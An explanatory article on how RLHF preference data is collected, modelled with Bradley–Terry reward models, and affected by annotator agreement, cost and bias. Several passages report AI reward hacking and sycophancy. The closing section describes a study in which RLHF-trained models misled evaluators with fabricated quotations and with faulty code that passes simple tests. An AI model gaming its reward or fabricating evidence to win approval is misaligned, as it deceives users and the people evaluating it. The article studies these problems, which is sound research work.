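# Collecting human preference rankings over model responses: cost, expertise and thumbs-up feedback

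## How people's choices between responses become training data

Chat models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude start as large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training turns them into assistants. Part of that training uses preference data, which records which of several answers to the same request a person preferred. Developers collect this data because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful, honest or well-judged answer, but people can often recognise one. The best-known way of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

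The technique is older than chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the technique to written requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their sequence of steps is still the standard one.

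### From a prompt to six comparisons

A prompt is the text someone gives a language model, and a response is the text the model produces in reply. The model writes a response one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same prompt again usually produces a different response. Drawing several responses to one prompt this way is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely words. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, describes sampling each pair of responses from two versions of the model, at varied temperatures, to make the pairs more diverse.

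Suppose a model has produced four responses, A, B, C and D, to a request for advice on a leaking tap. An annotator, a person paid to judge responses under written instructions, ranks them B, D, A, C, from best to worst. That ranking contains six comparisons: B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C, and A over C. In general, a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each response is paired with K − 1 others and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice. Five responses give ten comparisons and nine give 36.

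The six comparisons produced by ranking four responses all come from one person's reading, so an annotator who misjudges one response can get three of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues, whose annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, found that this dependence also caused a problem in training. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the model fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together fixed the problem.

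### Why people judge instead of writing

A developer could instead pay people to write excellent responses and train the model to imitate them. Developers commonly do this first, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But noticing a difference between two existing answers is easier than writing a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this as one of the core reasons the method works. Christiano and colleagues had made the same point with robots. Hardly anyone can demonstrate how to move a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape, but a person with no training can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

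Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the person who gave them. Meta's developers came close to that limit. They compared 180 handwritten answers with their model's own samples and found the samples often competitive, so they moved annotators from writing answers to comparing them. *Llama 2* reports that they ended up with 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning and more than 1.4 million comparisons.

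Choosing between two responses can still be hard. Lambert reproduces a pair that a test version of ChatGPT once showed side by side, with content so similar that the choice between them would be mostly noise.

### Better than the alternatives, not good

The preferred response in a comparison may be poor, since the annotator only has to judge it better than the one shown next to it. Lambert points out that a model can learn from well-labelled pairs even when every response in them is wrong. This is possible because training uses the difference between the two responses.

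*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model, a small version of Llama, averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings changed almost nothing. The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the pairs without the separate scoring model described below.

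The effect also appears in ordinary quality, on a smaller scale. When the same researchers trained a larger Llama to imitate the better answers from weaker models, its average across eight standard benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. When they instead trained it to prefer those answers over worse ones, the average rose to 64.5. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems in which both solutions were wrong. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 71.9%, compared with 73.0% for conventional pairs of a right and a wrong solution. These gains are small, and even training on pairs that favoured a wrong solution over a right one produced some improvement, so part of the effect probably has little to do with which answer was correct.

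Annotators can give useful judgements even when none of the responses is excellent. But the heading experiment also shows how training can exaggerate an irrelevant trait that the winning responses share. If annotators lean towards longer answers, for example, training can make responses much longer than any they chose.

### The reward model

People's comparisons cover only the responses they have read, but the next stage of training needs a score for every new response the chat model generates. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number after the end of the response. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses but can then score a single response on its own.

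The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses i and j to the same prompt have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers i is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

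Say the reward model currently gives B a score of 1.2 and D a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer B. To train it, developers need a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives step by step, the natural candidate is the negative logarithm of that probability:

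$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The annotator did prefer B, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the annotator preferred D, it would have been 1.17. A model that gave both responses the same score would incur 0.69 either way. (That this number looks like the 69% is a coincidence; it is the natural logarithm of 2.)

Now let the reward model give A a score of 0.6 and C a score of −0.3. It then has A and D in the wrong order, and the six comparisons look like this:

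| Annotator's choice | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| B over A | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| D over A | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| D over C | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |
| A over C | 0.9 | 71% | 0.34 |

The average loss is 0.43. Training gradually changes the model's internal numbers to lower this average over many thousands of prompts. The pressure on each pair is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.55 for the misordered pair of D and A and only 0.18 for B and C, which the model already separates well.

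Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every figure in the table unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises judging a reward model by tests such as how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, not by its raw scores.

The formula also relies on simplified assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences never run in a circle, one number can capture everything people care about in a response, only the difference between two such numbers matters, and judgements do not depend on who the annotator is. Real preference data often violate these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula at the outset to include a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly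 better. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

A reward model trained on people's choices predicts those choices much more accurately when people see a clear difference between the two responses. Compared with 50% for random guessing, Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had marked it as significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when the annotator had been unsure or had seen a negligible difference.

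### Training the chat model against the score

In the last step the chat model samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the cycle repeats with another prompt. Lambert writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the original model}$$

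The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the chat model can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward without giving better responses. Meta also used a simpler procedure, in which the developers sampled many responses to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained the chat model to imitate it.

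The reward model learns from the chat model's earlier responses, so it becomes less accurate as the chat model improves and its responses change. Meta's team therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the model. Practitioners call such data on-policy, meaning that the judgements concern responses from the model being trained or a close predecessor. Because older preference data become less useful, developers have to budget for collecting new data repeatedly.

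### Rankings, ratings, strength and ties

A ranking records the order of several responses, while a rating scores one response alone, typically from 1 to 5. Annotators who give ratings have to keep the meaning of a 4 the same across prompts and days. Kaufmann and colleagues describe judgements of a single item as lacking any grounding, which makes them hard to give consistently, whereas a comparison provides its own reference point. They also caution that a single comparison carries little information, and that a longer ranking carries more but takes more mental effort.

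Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had received the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale evidently leaves out differences that people can see. Sometimes the two methods contradict each other outright. In one example from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who directly compared two decent responses faulted one as "a bit unnatural" beside the other.

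A ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another, so many developers also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Meta's annotators chose the better response and then one of four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practice, reports that the company then discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, ignoring their strength.

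Meta used the grades to subtract a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so a strongly preferred response needs a larger score lead to get the same loss. With a margin of 1, the comparison of B and D above would have a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, even though the model ranks them correctly. Wang and colleagues tried this and a simpler variant that multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, while the one trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Using the strength of preference therefore seems to help slightly.

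The basic loss does not account for ties. Christiano and colleagues let people declare two clips equally good and recorded this as half a vote for each, which pulls the two scores together. They discarded pairs that people could not compare at all. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to give ties a probability of their own. Nvidia's team offered no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers, though annotators could reject both responses as invalid. Ties still arose because annotators disagreed. After averaging several annotators' answers, the team found no overall preference in 22% of the samples and excluded them from training.

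### What a thumbs click records

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chat response collect much less information than a comparison between responses. The user sees only one response, and the click stores one of two values. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls this kind of interface "a single bit".

In the leaking tap example, if the user receives only response D and clicks thumbs up, the log records only D and the thumbs-up. It does not include B, which the annotator would have ranked first, so nobody can tell from the log that the model could give better advice. Nor would a thumbs-down show that A and C were worse. The user presumably compared D with something, perhaps a search result or an earlier conversation, but the click does not record what.

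The Bradley–Terry loss needs scores for two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click rates only one response. Matching a thumbs-up on one prompt with a thumbs-down on another does not help much, since one user may have asked for a synonym and the other for a tax calculation. Some methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, can learn from unpaired clicks, but they need a different loss.

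Users rarely click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, received a thumbs up or down. One company's coding tool may not be typical, but the paper's explanation, that people have little reason to interrupt their work, would apply to most products. Model developers also can't tell from a missing rating whether the user was satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which studied written feedback rather than clicks, found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages and observed that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Presumably some dissatisfied users do too.

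Developers choose separately what kind of feedback to collect and whom to collect it from. Users, as well as paid staff, can compare responses. ChatGPT has shown its users two responses and asked which they prefer, and visitors to the public site Arena choose between responses from competing models. In everyday products, though, thumbs buttons are far more common than side-by-side choices.

### Who should do the judging

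For some prompts, a program can check the response, for example by checking a sum or running code. For the rest, developers need judgements from trained annotators, from specialist annotators hired for their professional or academic knowledge of the subject, from users, or from other models, whose judgements are called AI feedback. Developers can combine these sources, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies that build them.

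Preference data can come from annotators, specialists, users or models, and advocates of these four sources disagree partly about cost and partly about what each signal measures. Annotators are paid to read every response in a ranking, and specialists charge more for the same work. A user's click costs the developer almost nothing, and a model can judge any number of responses at any time. Annotators follow someone else's written instructions to judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Users know why they asked a question but may not know whether the answer is true. Specialists are supposed to know, and one can test whether their labels differ from other people's. A model's judgment depends on its training, which may have included preference data from any of the other three sources.

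## The case for trained annotators who rank responses

A developer who pays annotators can choose who judges, which responses they read and what should count as better. Users who click thumbs up or down bring their own questions and standards, and rarely explain their ratings. The developer can also change the standard when the purpose changes. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

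Instructions to annotators can be very specific. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators comparing code to check whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Annotators working in languages other than English had to mark down any response in the wrong language.

Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger produce a constant flow of user reactions, but Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, still made annotators' comparisons the largest part of the reward. The reaction data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas the team could closely control the quality and make-up of the comparisons.

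A developer can also check paid annotators' work by giving several of them the same comparison or mixing in questions with known answers, and can then retrain or dismiss those who do poorly. Developers learned to do this partly because an early project went wrong.

### From four-way choices to a chat window

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired annotators through the data-labelling company Scale AI to pick the best of four texts. Showing four at once let annotators judge more candidates for each prompt they read. Depending on the task, they chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage of fiction, or the best summary of a news article or Reddit post. They worked from a few lines of instructions and up to about a hundred examples that the researchers had judged.

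Two of the researchers, judging the same four texts, picked the same one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The hired annotators matched the researchers, or each other, only 38% to 46% of the time. (The paper's text and its table assign these figures to different pairings, but all of them fall in that range.)

This was good enough for the fiction tasks. With 5,000 judgements, the trained model's continuations beat the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The results were worse for summaries, where after 60,000 judgements the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and an annotator in a hurry can quickly confirm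 that a copied sentence is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

This was hard to catch because new judgements entered training while it was running. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers recommended collecting judgements in batches instead, with time to check each batch. In another case, a programming error reversed the reward overnight. Annotators had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model was producing only sexually explicit text. After this, the researchers also suggested letting any annotator halt a run.

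The same group's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), changed both the schedule and the relationship with annotators. The researchers first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on, and were paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes arranged video calls to talk through disagreements, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

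Before comparing two summaries, each annotator wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement throughout.

On one set of two-way comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred summaries from a small model trained on these judgements to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

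Ouyang and colleagues then applied these methods to a wide range of requests. They chose about 40 contractors using a test of how well people spotted harmful responses and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues kept each prompt's comparisons together in training because shuffling them repeats each response too often. When a prompt has nine responses, each one appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through shuffled data adjusts the reward model on it eight times, and such models begin to memorise their examples after one pass. When the comparisons stay together, the reward model scores each response only once, which also saves computing time. They averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs so that a prompt with nine responses wouldn't count six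 times as much as a prompt with four.

Anthropic managed its annotators more loosely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators talked with the model, and at each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and carried on from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The annotators came from the online job platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and early on about 20 of them produced some 80% of the data. The researchers vetted them by reading samples of their side of the conversations, on the theory that someone who writes well and asks interesting questions will also judge well. The researchers did not check the annotators' choices, and they largely let annotators decide what "helpful" meant.

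When the researchers later judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues had hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light checking, and they partly did. Their largest reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators had.

They also came to regret how they collected safety data. They asked annotators to provoke harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of the two, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful. They believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have annotators choose the better reply instead.

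### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Developers now commonly buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage annotators. According to Lambert, the buyer first has to find a vendor with capacity, since vendors favour large or well-known customers. The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents covering priorities and unusual cases.

The instructions that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3 show how much work a single comparison can involve. Annotators first flag any task that nobody should rate, for example because it contains real personal information. They then score each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities and write 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. Finally, they say which response is better and by how much, with another 10 to 50 words of explanation. They may use a search engine to check facts, but not a chatbot.

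After agreeing on instructions, the developer waits for a slot. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and developers need to book early for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and code. Comparisons then arrive weekly, typically for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer examines each batch and works out with the vendor what to change, and usually discards more of the data than in later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

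A team that is new to RLHF may see no gain from the comparisons it collects and still have to keep collecting them, using responses from a model it has lost confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

The largest collections are far bigger than those of the early projects. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, in 14 stages by Lambert's count. Nvidia's public HelpSteer3 dataset has 40,476 pairs of responses, and three to five people judged each pair independently. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part, so each contributed at most a few dozen judgements on average.

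Office hours are not feasible with 6,400 annotators, so Wang and colleagues controlled quality through entry requirements and by filtering samples afterwards. The entry requirements were stricter for science, code and languages than for general prompts. They dropped every sample in which any annotator had rejected both responses as invalid. For the rest, they kept the three judgements closest to each other and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points on the preference scale.

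The vendor can also influence the results, even when the buyer writes the instructions. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged responses to the general, science and code prompts, tended to state clear preferences. Annotators from Translated, who judged the other languages, more often called a response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, though easier prompts in the second group could also explain the difference.

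### Why judgements of an old model go stale

Weekly batches also keep the comparisons on-policy as the chat model improves. Suppose a chat model often ignores half of a question. Annotators will prefer the complete answers, and the reward model will learn to score them highly. Once training has removed this fault, nearly every response is complete, and the old comparisons offer little help in choosing between them. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that among pairs in which both responses scored well, the reward model predicted people's choices less accurately as the scores rose.

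Nie and colleagues measured how quickly the problem appears. They trained four reward models on a growing set of comparisons from late 2024 and tested each model on all four batches. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
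|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

On stored conversations, each model predicted its newest training batch about as well as the older ones, but its accuracy fell to between 55% and 62% on batches it had not yet seen. On live conversations between annotators and the characters, accuracy on unseen batches was between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. Users' requests and the product also changed between batches, so these figures probably overstate the effect of changes in the chat model alone.

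The old comparisons kept some value, since adding new batches did not make the reward models worse at predicting them. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. A developer who rewrote the guidelines every month would risk training on contradictory judgements.

Ziegler and colleagues had already tested more directly whether fresh comparisons help. They trained one summarisation model on judgements collected throughout training, and another on the same number of judgements of the original model's summaries. Annotators preferred the first model's summaries about two thirds of the time. Collecting judgements throughout training made no difference on the fiction tasks, perhaps because those needed so little data.

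The same problem limits public datasets. The responses in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are already old for anyone training a newer model. They can still be useful for training reward models. When Wang and colleagues published the data, reward models trained on it beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. But Lambert points to research in which RLHF worked better with comparisons of responses from the developer's own model than with popular datasets pooled from many models.

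### What 73% agreement means

The agreement rate is how often two people judging the same comparison choose the same response. For general annotators it is usually close to 73%. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% between annotators and researchers across their training data, and Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% between annotators.

The projects used different numbers of options, so the last column of this table puts their agreement rates on a common scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

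| Project and people compared | Options | Agreement | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: researchers with each other | 4 | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| OpenAI, 2019: hired annotators with researchers or each other | 4 | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020: annotators with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022: annotators with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, 2022: annotators with researchers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

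The closely managed groups did about twice as well as the others. This is weak evidence for training annotators, because the tasks differed and a short summary may be easier to judge than an open-ended conversation. Screening does not seem to explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

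The published literature does not settle the matter either. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract annotation details from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often left out whether annotators had been trained, and many gave no agreement figures.

How often does a single annotator get it wrong? Suppose that every comparison has a better response, and that each annotator independently finds it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

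$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 72% corresponds to a p of about 0.83, so each person errs roughly one time in six. In reality the error rate varies with the comparison. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. That suggests much of the disagreement came from things people had overlooked or not thought through, although some researchers may have agreed without being persuaded.

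People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%. The participants were also judging answers to their own questions, without the training that professional annotators get. Even so, 73% agreement between two people seems less disappointing if one person cannot reliably repeat a choice after three days.

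Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement for HelpSteer3, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed samples, so it describes the data they kept, not how often their annotators originally agreed. Their measure also treats "slightly better" and "much better" as different answers and penalises large gaps between ratings most heavily, so it is not comparable with the adjusted figures above.

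Forty annotators who agree with each other could still share unusual tastes. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The preferences evidently carry over to other annotators hired in the same way, but the test does not show whether they carry over to the public. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values in general.

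### One judgement or three

One remedy for disagreement is to ask several people and take the majority. If each person is right 83% of the time, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time and should agree with an equally reliable researcher about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one person. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this, agreement rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one judgement for most comparisons, because judging one pair three times takes as much effort as judging three different pairs once.

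Nie and colleagues tested this trade-off in 2026. They took pairs of responses from user conversations and had three annotators judge which response in each pair was more engaging. They then trained reward models on three versions of the results: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all the judgements, including contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen judgement per pair. The table shows the percentage of the annotators' choices that each model predicted.

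| Judgements used for training | Tested on single judgements | Tested on unanimous judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 |
| All, including contradictory ones | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| One per pair, at random | 60.2 | 71.0 |

Single judgements were as good as unanimous ones for training a reward model, and a second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, gave a similar result. But single judgements were a poor test of the trained models. They showed almost no gain from training, while unanimous judgements showed a gain of about four percentage points.

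Random mistakes matter less in training because they largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had also seen signs of this. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve their reward model, and keeping comparisons that annotators felt unsure about worked better than dropping them. In a test, by contrast, a correct prediction counts as an error whenever the human judgement is wrong. If one in six judgements were wrong at random, a real improvement of four points would appear as less than three. The unanimous pairs are also easier, since even the untrained model did eight points better on them, so the 71% on that set can't be assumed to hold for other pairs.

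A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on one judgement for each of many pairs, and the rest on repeated judgements of a smaller test set. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste, and that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter agreement between annotators in the training data too.

### Length, formatting and other shared habits

Annotators' mistakes cancel out only if they make different ones. When most annotators lean the same way, more comparisons reinforce that preference in the reward model. The copied summaries of 2019 were one example, and the best-known is a preference for longer answers. A longer answer looks more thorough, and an annotator can see its length without reading it.

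Stiennon and colleagues expected this and used only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Their models still learned to write summaries towards the upper end of that range. When the researchers adjusted for length, people's preference for the largest model's summaries over the human ones fell by about five percentage points, to around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only by imitation, so a developer who had not checked for it would have overestimated the improvement.

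Formatting can mislead in the same way, as the experiment with bold headings showed in an extreme form. Nie and colleagues removed pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The reward model can't learn to prefer longer responses from pairs of equal length. The researchers also counted such features, including stock phrases like "I feel like...", in chosen and rejected responses, to catch a habit before training amplified it. When one version of the chat model began to overuse emojis, they changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer.

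A longer response is sometimes better because of what it adds. If a developer filters out every pair with a large difference in length, the reward model never learns when extra detail is worth reading. Telling annotators how long a good answer should be deals with the problem more directly, provided that they follow the instructions.

Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of truth. A program can count words more easily than it can tell deserved agreement from flattery, and few developers think to mention sycophancy in their instructions. Anthropic's chat window may encourage sycophancy, because the person who states an opinion in the conversation also chooses the reply. Lambert raises a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether one person should write the prompt and another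 judge the responses. Splitting these tasks would make live conversations impractical, since each turn depends on the reply chosen in the previous one.

Annotators are also too easily impressed by confident claims they haven't checked. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model trained on the annotators' choices had a similar weakness. In one test, it gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538 than to an admission of not knowing the answer. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the test was unlike anything in the training data. But an annotator who did not know the number of electors could easily have made the same choice.

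## The case for specialists, and whether their labels differ

The case for hiring specialists is that annotators who miss an error, such as a wrong number of presidential electors, must still choose a response, so they judge by what they can see, like fluency, detail or confidence. Training on those choices then makes responses look better without making them more accurate.

Suppose response A is correct but plain, while response B is polished and contains an error. Annotators who notice the error choose A, and the others choose B. If a share q of them notice it, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score difference that a well-trained reward model will settle on:

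$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 30% notice the error, the difference is −0.85, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and more judgements from similar people will only reinforce the mistake. If 70% notice, the difference is +0.85. Specialists therefore need to catch the error more than half the time, but not every time.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as an unusually clear example of the problem. Annotators can tell real sources from invented ones if they check, but checking is expensive, and developers skip it when they collect preferences. A specialist who knows the literature may spot an invented paper without looking it up.

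### Training a model to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to observe this. They used small models and two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

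For the questions, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model built from users' choices on Arena, and another against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

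Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to 250 questions, with three minutes for each. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged programs for 250 puzzles, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

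| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong responses approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. People approved more responses in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points for the version trained on Arena choices.

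Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported its answer with fabricated quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong responses misled people far less often.

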